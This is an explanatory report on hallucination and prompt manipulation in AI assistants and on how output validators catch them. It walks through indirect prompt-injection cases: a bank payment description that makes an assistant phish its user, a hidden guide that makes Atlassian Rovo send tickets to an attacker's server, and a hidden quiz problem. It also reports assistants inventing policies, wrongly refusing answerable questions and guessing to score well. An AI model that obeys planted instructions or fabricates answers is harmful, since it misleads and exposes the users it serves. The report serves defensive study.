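# Hallucination and Prompt Manipulation in AI Assistants, and How Well Output Checks Catch Them

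## What output validation is and the two failures it is meant to catch

An AI assistant is a product built on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies use assistants to answer customers, search documents and carry out small jobs such as booking a return. Output validation means checking an assistant's finished answer, or an action it proposes, before the answer reaches the user or the action takes effect. The validator, which does the checking, can be a few lines of code, a second language model or an employee. Validation is meant to catch two failures. One is hallucination, in which the assistant states as fact something that is false or that none of its sources support. The other is prompt manipulation, in which someone writes text that makes the assistant do something its operator or user did not intend.

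Output validation is one of several safeguards. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and operators filter user inputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, finds that no single safeguard is reliable in every context and suggests layering them. It rates input and output filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but notes that they require extra computing and that some attacks get past them.

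### One request, from question to delivery

OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails* (2024), a tutorial for programmers, uses a returns policy under which a customer who simply dislikes an item gets a full refund within 30 days of ordering, half the price back from day 31 to day 60, and nothing after that. Suppose a customer ordered a shirt 45 days ago, dislikes the design and asks the shop's AI assistant for her money back.

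Before the customer types anything, the shop has written standing instructions, called the system prompt, that tell the assistant to be polite, stick to orders and returns, and follow the policy. Software adds her question to the system prompt. In a step called retrieval, it then searches the shop's files and fetches whatever looks relevant, here the returns policy and her order record. The model receives all of this as one long text, with no separate channels for instructions and reference material. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many of the security weaknesses of such products to this lack of separation.

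The model then produces a draft answer or a tool call, which is a request for software to do something, such as issue a refund. In an assistant that works in several steps, the result of each tool call goes back into the text and the model runs again. One customer question can therefore produce several outputs, any of which may need checking.

OpenAI's tutorial validates output with a judge model, a language model that assesses a model's output. The judge receives the policy, the conversation and the draft, and scores each sentence 0 or 1 on four criteria: factual accuracy, relevance, compliance with company policy, and coherence with the conversation. A sentence passes only if it scores 1 on all four, and for accuracy the judge has to quote the line of the policy that supports it. One of the tutorial's sample drafts tells a customer that he cannot have a refund because he ordered within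 the last 60 days. This scores 0 for accuracy because the policy grants him at least half. A method that uses fewer resources, which *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) lists among defences against jailbreaks, has the model check its own answer for harmful content.

If the draft passes, the software delivers the answer or carries out the action.

### Hallucination: false, or merely unsupported?

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines hallucination as inaccurate or misleading information that an AI system presents as factual. The standard for judging inaccuracy has changed over time. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then used it for anything the source document did not support, even if it was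 true. Once models began answering questions without a source document, the word increasingly came to mean factual error.

Liu and colleagues use Sherlock Holmes to illustrate how definitions of hallucination conflict. A model is given a passage that places Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where he lives, it answers that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues propose that the evaluator first choose a reference (a document, a database, the real world) and a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict. The evaluator then judges each claim in the answer, meaning each checkable statement, as true, false or unknown against that reference. The answer contains a hallucination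 if at least one claim is false.

*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness errors, which are inconsistent with the source whether or not they are true, from factuality errors, which are false claims whatever the source contains. Either can occur without the other, as Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) show in *HalluLens* with two answers about the Olympics. In the first, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games. By late 2024 that is false, but it is consistent with the training data. In the second, a model is given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and answers "Paris", which is true but contradicts the document. Bang and colleagues would call only the Paris answer a hallucination.

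The definition determines what a validator has to compare the answer with. Suppose the shop shortened its refund period last week and nobody updated the file. An assistant that offers the old terms is faithful to its source but factually wrong, and a validator that compares the answer with the file will pass it. OpenAI's tutorial seems to include the opposite case by accident. Its example of a good answer tells the customer that he ordered the shirt within the last 30 days and so qualifies for a full refund. That may well be true, but the tutorial scores it as accurate even though neither the conversation nor the policy contains an order date to support it.

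A shop would not want either mistake to reach a customer, so the practical definition of a hallucination is the wide one, a statement presented as fact that is false or that the available sources do not support. This includes the "unknown" claims that Liu and colleagues leave out and the out-of-date answers that Bang and colleagues classify separately. For assistants that act, the definition must also cover actions. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, count erroneous operations as well as erroneous sentences, so a tool call that refunds an order the customer never mentioned would qualify.

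### Prompt manipulation: jailbreaks and injections

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the assistant to produce output it should refuse. In a harmless case, a customer might get the returns assistant to write an insulting limerick about his neighbour, even though the model's developer trained it to decline abusive writing.

In direct prompt injection, the user types instructions that override the operator's. For example, a student might tell a shop's assistant to do his algebra homework when the shop set it up to handle returns.

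Indirect prompt injection places instructions in material the assistant reads, such as an email, a web page or a database record. For example, a sock seller could hide instructions in a product description that make the assistant recommend those socks to people who asked about shirts, even though they typed nothing unusual. NIST points out that the user is often the one harmed in these attacks.

Writers sometimes swap the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection". In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a blog note on an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy, Willison objected that NIST had misclassified jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. The 2025 edition places both under a broader heading, "direct prompting attacks". The two can also overlap, since one message can override the operator's instructions to get forbidden output.

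### What a validator can do with a bad draft

Suppose the validator flags a draft that refuses any refund to the customer with the 45-day-old shirt. The bluntest response is to block the draft and show her an apology or a stock message instead. Databricks, a data-platform company, sells a hallucination check that blocks responses that appear to contain fabricated or unverifiable claims. The software can also have the model write a new draft, or repair only the faulty part, changing "no refund" to "half the price back". Or it can let the draft through with a warning that the customer should check the policy herself.

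The software can also hold the draft for an employee to review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls human oversight essential in some safety-critical applications, but people tend to trust automated output too readily and cannot keep pace with it. Holding or blocking is the sensible choice for a tool call that pays out money, because a warning is little use once the money has gone.

Operators can also run a validator without acting on its results. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers this as "detect mode", and its *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends using the mode to count a validator's mistakes before letting it block anything.

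All of these responses assume that the customer has not read the draft yet. That assumption fails for the many assistants that stream their answers, showing the text while the model is still producing it. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, part of the documentation for its validation toolkit, states that by default every check finishes before the user sees any output, and that the streaming option is faster but less safe.

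A common compromise is to check the answer in chunks. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming* describes software that collects a set number of tokens (words or fragments of words) and checks them together with the end of the previous chunk, so that it can detect problems that span two chunks. By default, the software sends each chunk to the user before checking it. If the check fails, the stream stops, but the user keeps the text that has already arrived. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default in which the software holds each chunk until the scan finishes, which adds some delay.

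NVIDIA advises chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as hallucination detection. Using chunks of 128 tokens reduces the delay, but the check may miss problems. *Qwen3Guard-Stream* goes further and classifies every token of the answer as safe, controversial or unsafe. Checking each token probably works better for abusive language than for wrong refund terms, because a sentence about refunds may only become false at its last word.

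Streaming also limits what a system can do when a check fails. Portkey, whose product sits between applications and models, can normally retry the request, fall back on an alternative or deny the response. For streamed answers, it does none of these automatically and only reports the result of the check. Tool calls are easier to handle. Software cannot run a partial call, so an operator can hold the call for a full check even while the surrounding text streams.

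### Counting hits and misses

How good is a given validator? Take 100 outputs, of which 10 are bad, and sort them by what the validator did.

| | Bad outputs | Good outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator flags | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Validator passes | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Five measures come out of this table:

- The base rate is the share of outputs that are bad before any check: 10 of 100, or 10%.
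- Recall is the share of bad outputs that the validator flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are in fact bad: 8 of 20, or 40%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs that the validator wrongly flags: 12 of 90, or about 13%.
- The residual error rate is the share of bad outputs among those that get through: 2 of 80, or 2.5%.

So this validator cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.5%, and holds up 12 good answers to do it. Writing $b$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the residual error rate is

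$$\frac{b(1-r)}{b(1-r)+(1-b)(1-f)}$$

Precision and the residual error rate both depend on $b$, so they change when bad outputs become rarer, even if the validator stays the same.

The meaning of "precision" and "recall" depends on what the tester counts as a hit. OpenAI's tutorial reports a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 1.00, and concludes that its judge model accurately identifies hallucinations. But its code counts an *accurate* answer as the hit. The recall of 1.00 means that the judge passed essentially every sentence from a good answer, a false-alarm rate of about zero. The precision of 0.97 means that about 3% of the sentences it passed came from answers labelled inaccurate, which is a residual error rate. Neither figure gives the share of bad answers that the judge caught. A validator that passed everything would also score 1.00 for recall, and it would score 0.97 for precision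 if 97% of the test sentences came from accurate answers, so these figures can't distinguish an excellent validator from a useless one. GPT-4o, the model that did the judging, also wrote and labelled the test conversations, ten for each of five policies, and the first ten that the tutorial prints are all labelled "accurate".

### Errors and opponents

Hallucination and prompt manipulation can both send the same false sentence to a validator. The shop's assistant may deny a refund because the model garbled the policy, or because somebody planted text in a page it read. NIST lists incorrect summaries among the results that researchers have obtained through indirect injection. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, warns that a jailbreak attempt may also yield text that looks forbidden but is itself hallucinated. Tests that count such text as a success overstate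 how often jailbreaks work.

The two failures differ in whether someone deliberately causes them. According to that survey, hallucinations are spontaneous errors, typically on unfamiliar or incomplete material. The model's next mistake does not depend on whether the validator caught the last one. An operator can therefore measure the validator's recall on a fair sample of past answers and expect it to stay roughly the same, as long as the model, the documents and the customers' questions don't change much.

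Someone trying to manipulate an assistant can see what gets blocked and try something else. The validator with 80% recall lets through one hallucinated answer in five. If an attacker makes ten attempts, each with the same one-in-five chance, the probability that at least one gets through is $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%, even if the attacker learns nothing from the failures. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* puts the actual success rate of prompt injection at about 50% when attackers get ten attempts. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the rate would be just under 7% per attempt, which would look respectable in a test that allowed only one.

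For the same reason, a defence's good score against known attacks is weak evidence that it will stop the next one. NIST wants researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, because new defences often look very powerful until an unforeseen type of attack gets through. Not every manipulator gets such quick feedback. The sock seller never sees what the assistant tells other customers, but he can open the chat window and ask about shirts himself.

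## Hallucination in deployed assistants: forms, causes and rates

During pretraining, a language model learns to write by predicting the next word in a very large collection of text. This training favours text that resembles the collection, and a wrong date in the right format resembles it about as closely as the right date does. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) builds a mathematical argument on this point. It also gives a second cause of hallucination, which is that developers grade models in a way that rewards guessing.

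Their opening example is a question typed into ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek in November 2025, asking what PGGB stands for. The three products gave three different expansions, all wrong, one of them an investment fund supposedly traded in New York. None replied that it didn't know or asked for context.

### Facts that appear only once

The argument starts from an easier task than writing, namely sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them random falsehoods of the same kind. A language model can sort this pile, because it assigns a probability to every possible text: count a statement as valid if its probability is above a certain cut-off, and as an error otherwise. A falsehood that lands above the cut-off is one the model sorts wrongly, and also one it is fairly likely to write. From this link Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on false output:

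$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements, and $|V|/|E|$ is small for a question like a person's birthday, which has 364 wrong answers. The last term, $\delta$, is the model's miscalibration, measured as the gap between the probability it gives to statements above the cut-off and how often such statements occur in the training text. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero. So if true and false statements are hard to tell apart, the model must write many false ones, even if its training text contained no errors.

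Spelling errors are easy to identify because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model can't infer a birthday missing from its training text from the others. A statistical method from Alan Turing uses the share of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate the share not seen at all. Building on this, Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts correction terms that total roughly one percentage point for a billion training examples. Country capitals appear often in training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

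The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that answers "I don't know" to every question never hallucinates, though it is useless and badly calibrated in the sense of $\delta$. Training after pretraining can move a model partway toward this behavior, so the 20% figure does not predict how often a finished product will hallucinate.

One-off facts don't explain every error either. Titles of books and articles tend to recur across the web, yet models have long made up references. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the model storing such facts less reliably than a database does. They may be right, but this explanation is looser, since one could blame almost any remaining error on a poor model.

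### Grading that pays for guesses

Developers compare finished models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, again uses the example of a person's birthday. A model that guesses "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, so over thousands of questions it outscores a model that answers "I don't know".

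If a wrong answer instead loses $L$ points, a model with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p - L(1-p)$ from answering and zero from declining.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Wrong answer costs 1 | Wrong answer costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, answering always scores better than declining. A penalty of $L$ makes answering the better choice only when the probability of being correct, $p$, exceeds $L/(1+L)$, which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3.

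Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Under WildBench's marking instructions, "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains factual errors.

The ranking of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, depends on how wrong answers are scored. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, it scores −56 per hundred questions, against −5 for GPT-5-mini.

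The incentive clearly exists, but how far it determines what companies sell is harder to say. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though an earlier model that guessed more often had higher accuracy. The experiments show which behaviour the scores favour, but not how much less products would hallucinate if the scores changed.

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust. They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question. An operator who tells an assistant to answer only when it is sure should probably expect it to become more cautious, but not cautious enough.

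### Errors with the evidence in view

The returns assistant does not have to recall the refund policy from its training, because retrieval adds the policy to its prompt. This removes the problem of recalling rare facts, but other causes of hallucination remain.

Current models seldom misread what they can directly observe, but they make more errors when predicting the effects of an action. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested models in small simulated worlds where software records the true state of everything, so no human has to label the answers. In a grid of rooms and objects, GPT-5.5 gave false answers to 0.4% of questions about what it could currently observe and 25.3% of questions about what an action would cause, involving fire, floods and pressure plates. Claude Opus 4.6 had rates of 3.7% and 20.1%, and switching on its extended reasoning raised the 20.1% to 25.2%.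 A grid game differs greatly from a shop, but the pattern seems likely to apply there too, since working out what happens to a refund after a partial exchange is harder than copying "30 days" from a policy.

Assistants that act through tools can make errors without stating anything false. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts such errors by whether the action contradicts the instructions, the record of earlier steps, or the current state of the screen. In one of its simulated workplaces, an assistant had to message two colleagues about their passwords. It wrote to Mike, then tried to open the chat with Mark. The click failed and the screen showed that Mike's chat was still open, but the assistant sent Mark's password to Mike anyway. The text of that message could have been accurate, so a validator would have needed to see the recipient as well as the text to catch the error.

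In another case, a colleague asked the assistant something outside its task, and it gave an estimate of "1-2 weeks" that wasn't based on anything it had been given. This is the same problem as with PGGB.

### A field test in Korean finance

Companies rarely publish how often their assistants hallucinate, but *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an internal field test of a financial chatbot already in service. The researchers, from the Korean university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank, built a Korean benchmark for programs that detect hallucinations and used the field test to check that its categories matched real errors. They attribute the chatbot, which answers from retrieved documents, only to "an industry partner".

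Human assessors read 2,265 answers and flagged 960 as errors. These included hallucinations, mishandled prompt attacks, answers that needed trimming and outdated source documents. Financial experts then examined 434 of the 960 and confirmed 224 as hallucinations.

| What went wrong | Confirmed cases | Share of 224 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated detail | 73 | 33% |
| Answered although the documents held no answer | 65 | 29% |
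| Contradicted the documents or the earlier conversation | 45 | 20% |
| Missed the point of the question | 21 | 9% |
| Refused although the documents held the answer | 11 | 5% |
| Unsupported opinion | 9 | 4% |

Fabricated details and answers without evidence, both of which add something the documents do not contain, made up over 60% of the cases. Contradictions were less common, and about half of them were wrong numbers.

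Of the inspected errors, 51.6% were hallucinations. Cho and colleagues applied that share to all 960 flagged answers to get a rate for the whole service, which gives about 495 hallucinations, or 21.9% of the 2,265.

The calculation assumes that the 434 inspected errors resemble the 526 uninspected ones. If the inspectors picked the more suspicious ones, the true rate is lower. Confirmed hallucinations make up 9.9% of all answers, and the figure would be 33% if every uninspected error were also a hallucination. The calculation also assumes that the 1,305 answers the assessors passed contain no hallucinations. A fluent made-up detail is easy to miss on a first reading, and if 5% of those answers contained one, the rate would rise to nearly 25%.

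The estimate also depends on how hallucination is defined. It drops to about 19% if wrongful refusals and answers that miss the point are excluded, since these need not contain an unsupported statement. However, the test counted outdated documents as a separate kind of error, and some of the resulting answers were false, so they would be hallucinations under the wide definition.

"Roughly one answer in five" is therefore a fair summary for this chatbot, though with a wide margin of error. The same researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They gave 404 benchmark questions each to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, along with a prepared set of passages, and had a judge model label the answers. Counted by the same categories as in the field test, 35% of the responses were hallucinations. But two-thirds of those were wrongful refusals, nearly all by GPT-4o, which refused 186 questions it had the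 evidence to answer. Contradictions, unsupported additions and irrelevant answers together made up only 3.5% of GPT-4o's responses and 5.2% of Gemini's, against about 14% in the field test by the same extrapolation. Part of that gap may come from retrieval, because a live service has to find the right passages for every question, whereas the experiment supplied a prepared set.

### Answers with citations, on hard questions

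*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures for the strongest models on difficult material. Its benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model under test must cite sources for its factual claims.

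Outside programming, software splits each answer into claims, looks up the cited source and reads its full text where possible. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source does not exist, is misdescribed or does not support the claim. In one example from the paper, a claim cites a real benchmark correctly but describes its questions as time-sensitive, although its creators had insisted on answers that do not change over time. To save money, Fan and colleagues sampled 100 conversations in each non-programming field and up to five claims per answer. A programming answer counts as hallucinated if it contains even one invented package, function or argument.

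| Average hallucination rate by field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| All four | 60.0% | 30.2% |

The 30.2% hallucination rate was the lowest of any configuration tested. Search halved the average rate, but nearly all of the improvement came from research papers and medicine, and the rate rose slightly in programming. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on, search lowered the overall rate from 53.8% to 38.2% but raised it marginally in law, where invented citations have already ended up in court filings.

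Search is much better at preventing made-up references than made-up content. On research questions, Opus 4.5 gave a faulty reference for 38.6% of claims without search and 7.0% with it. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. The models could not open PDFs from the links they found, which Fan and colleagues suspect explains some of the remaining unsupported claims. Most readers check only that the link works and the paper exists, so they would miss these errors.

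In the fields that require citations, hallucination got worse as conversations grew longer. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later answers, since the model receives its own earlier text as part of the input and builds on it. In programming, hallucination lessened as conversations grew longer, apparently because follow-up questions there tend to narrow the task.

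In a side experiment relevant to the argument about guessing, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about real but obscure artworks and papers, and about others that the researchers had invented. The models declined to answer more often when the item did not exist. They tended to guess about the real items, which appear only rarely in the training text.

The 30% figure is not a reliable estimate of the error rate of AI assistants at the end of 2026. The questions are deliberately hard, the judge model's decisions about content matched those of human annotators only 88% of the time, and Opus 4.5 is no longer a leading model. Newer models would probably do better still, since GPT-5.2 hallucinated less than GPT-5 in the same test (58.8% against 71.8%, both without reasoning or search).

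### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a different kind of figure for current models, based on its benchmark of factual questions from fields in which people use models for work. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a "hallucination rate" of 59% at its maximum effort setting.

This does not mean that 59% of its answers are false. Artificial Analysis (2025) defines the rate as

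$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{abstentions}}$$

The rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra gives a wrong answer to 59% of those instead of declining, though it has the second-highest share of correct answers on the test, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

A model can therefore have a high rate but make few errors. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 8, for a rate of 60% (12 of 20). Another answers 30 correctly, gets 14 wrong and declines 56, for a rate of 20% (14 of 70). The first model's rate is three times as high, although it gave fewer wrong answers. On the SimpleQA results, the same formula gives 97% for o4-mini and 25% for GPT-5-mini.

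The rate can also change quickly. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor GPT-6 Astra. The later rise from 51% to 59% may not mean that OpenAI's models got worse, because the November article refers to version 1.1 of the test and the September figure may come from an earlier version. To discourage guessing, the firm also publishes an index that adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, the same penalty as in the middle column of the expected-score table.

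The figures 21.9%, 30.2% and 59% are shares of different things, so they can't be compared as estimates of the same quantity.

| Source | Rate | Share of what | What the model could consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | 21.9% | All answers | The service's documents |
| Fan and colleagues | 30.2% | Claims, or whole answers in programming | The web |
| Artificial Analysis | 59% | Questions not answered correctly | Nothing |

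Hallucination rates can be much higher per answer than per claim. If an answer contains five claims, each with an independent 30% chance of being hallucinated, the chance that at least one is hallucinated is $1-0.7^5$, or 83%. The rate also depends on what the model can consult. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the firm's benchmark, tests recall without search tools or supplied documents, so its results are weak evidence about an assistant that looks things up.

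For an operator choosing a validator, the Korean figure is the closest to a base rate because it is a share of all answers from a working product. But it comes from one chatbot with one set of documents, so a shop would have to sample its own chatbot's answers to estimate its rate.

### What false answers have led to

In April 2025 users of Cursor, a code editor with AI features, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one user wrote to the company's support address, an AI assistant signing as "Sam" replied that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. No such policy existed. Ars Technica reported that the reply spread on Reddit and several customers announced they were cancelling. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised and blamed the logouts on a change to login security. The company refunded the user and began labelling AI-written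 support emails. The 65 Korean cases of answering without evidence are the same kind of failure, in which a customer asks for a reason and the assistant makes one up because it has none to give.

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that he could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if he had already travelled. The answer linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and flew, and Air Canada refused his claim.

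Air Canada argued, in the tribunal's paraphrase, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, holding that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot, and that a customer has no reason to check one part of the site against another. It found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place in November 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so the software may not have been a language model, but this made no difference to the airline's liability. Checking the chatbot's answer against the page it linked to could have caught the mistake.

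Developers have fared better than Air Canada. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit from a web link, and the summary accused Mark Walters, a radio host with no part in the case, of embezzling money. Riehl checked the claim, found that it was false and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company. The court found, among other reasons, that a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact given ChatGPT's warnings about errors, and that Walters had suffered no harm.

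The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the same outcome in a ruling that became public in January 2026. A user had asked an AI app about a university and received false information. When he objected, the app produced a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the developer. The court held that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a binding promise, and that the promise did not bind the developer either. It found the developer not at fault because the company had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to improve accuracy.

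These decisions come from three legal systems, and none binds the others. But the differences in their facts should worry a shop more than a model developer. Moffatt asked Air Canada about its own terms, on its own website, and lost money by acting on the answer. A shop whose returns assistant misstates the refund policy is in much the same position as Air Canada.

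## Prompt manipulation in deployed assistants: routes, effects and visible traces

Air Canada's chatbot gave its wrong answer without anyone trying to mislead it. Deliberate attempts to mislead an assistant can work because the model receives instructions and reference material as one text and cannot reliably identify whose instructions it should follow.

### Instructions and data in one text

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) says he coined the term "prompt injection" and named it after SQL injection, an older attack on websites. In SQL injection, a visitor types a database command into a form field meant for something else, such as a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the visitor's text to the database separately from their own command, so that the database never runs the text as a command.

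David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 note from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models can't be repaired in the same way. A database treats commands differently from data, but a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, so developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using its authority on the attacker's behalf. Operators should therefore assume that a successful injection lets the attacker do anything the assistant's tools allow, which for the returns assistant would include issuing refunds.

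Developers try to restore the separation by labelling each part of the text as coming from the system prompt, the user or a tool, and by training models not to obey text from tools. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well these labels work inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. They then labelled text written in the style of a user as tool output. In three models, the probe gave this text a 79% to 88% probability of being user text, which would have been close to zero if the labels worked.

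The same measurement predicts which attacks succeed. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent (an assistant that acts through tools) send out private data. The success rate rose from 2% when the probe measured the least confusion about the source to 70% when it measured the most. Models seem to identify the speaker largely by how the text sounds, which an attacker controls.

### How the planted text gets in

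Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced and named indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In one of their demonstrations, hidden text on a web page steered Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user had the page open beside it. They also sorted the dangers by what the attacker achieves, so that the list would stay useful as techniques changed. The categories are stolen information, fraud, intrusion into other systems, malware, distorted summaries and assistants that stop working.

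Almost any text an assistant reads can be a route for prompt manipulation, including CVs, support tickets, calendar invitations and uploaded files. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) gives a harmless example. Howard gave two assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with five numbered questions and asked for worked answers. Both got the algebra right, but they also solved a sixth problem that was not visible on the page. Howard had put it in the file where text-extraction software would find it. The assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the problem anyway.

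### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An attacker can steal data through an assistant that has access to private data, reads content the attacker can write, and can send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Email is an obvious way to send data out, but loading an image or showing the user a link can also be enough, because a web address can carry data.

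A personal agent that reads its owner's mail and does their shopping often meets all three conditions. The mailbox holds private data such as receipts and password resets, and anyone who knows the address can put text in it. An agent that can send messages or fill in a checkout form can also pass on what it has read. The returns assistant may be safer. It can look up order records, and it reads product descriptions that outside sellers write. But if all it can do is show text to the customer whose records it looked up, an attacker can't receive the data unless the chat window loads images from other websites.

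Willison lists 17 cases of this weakness in real products between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which stolen data could leave. This stops the theft, but the assistant can still follow a stranger's instructions. It also doesn't protect users who combine tools from several suppliers themselves, because no single vendor controls the combination.

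The three conditions apply only to data theft. If an agent can spend money, reading an attacker's text can be enough to make it buy something its owner did not want, and an assistant with no tools can still mislead its user.

### A two-cent transfer

The digital bank bunq has more than 20 million customers and an AI assistant in its app that answers questions about their accounts. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how their security company, Blue41, turned that assistant into a source of phishing (fraudulent messages that appear to come from a trusted sender).

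An attacker transfers €0.02 to a bank customer and puts instructions for the bank's AI assistant in the payment description. When the customer later opens the app and makes a routine request, such as to see her recent transactions, the software retrieves the records, including the two-cent transfer, and adds them to the model's input. The assistant follows the attacker's instructions and asks her to confirm her identity again, as if the bank required it. This is much more convincing than an ordinary phishing email because the request appears inside the bank's own app and can mention her real transactions.

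The assistant already had safeguards. A filter can easily catch a crude injection in a payment description, but the text that worked was hard to distinguish from an ordinary description when read on its own. It became dangerous only when the assistant retrieved it and used it to write an answer. The fake identity check was plainly visible in that answer, which is a reason to check outputs as well as inputs.

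Vissers and Van hamme carried out the attack as a controlled demonstration and confirmed that bunq's changes fixed the problem. They had discussed options with the bank, including giving the assistant fewer payment descriptions, restricting the links in its answers and monitoring it for unusual outputs.

### Work tickets on a stranger's server

The bunq customer would at least have seen a message she could question. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack that gives the user no visible sign. Rovo is an assistant that works across Atlassian's office software, including Jira, which tracks tasks as "tickets", and Confluence, which stores documents.

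In the demonstration, an employee uploads a guide he found online and asks Rovo to organise his tickets. The guide contains hidden instructions. Rovo searches the tickets and documents as expected, then opens a web address on the attacker's site, with text from the tickets and documents included in the address. The attacker's server logs every address requested, so the attacker can read the company's material there. Rovo does not ask for approval before opening the address. If the employee reopens the chat later, he finds sensible suggestions for his tickets and no sign of the theft.

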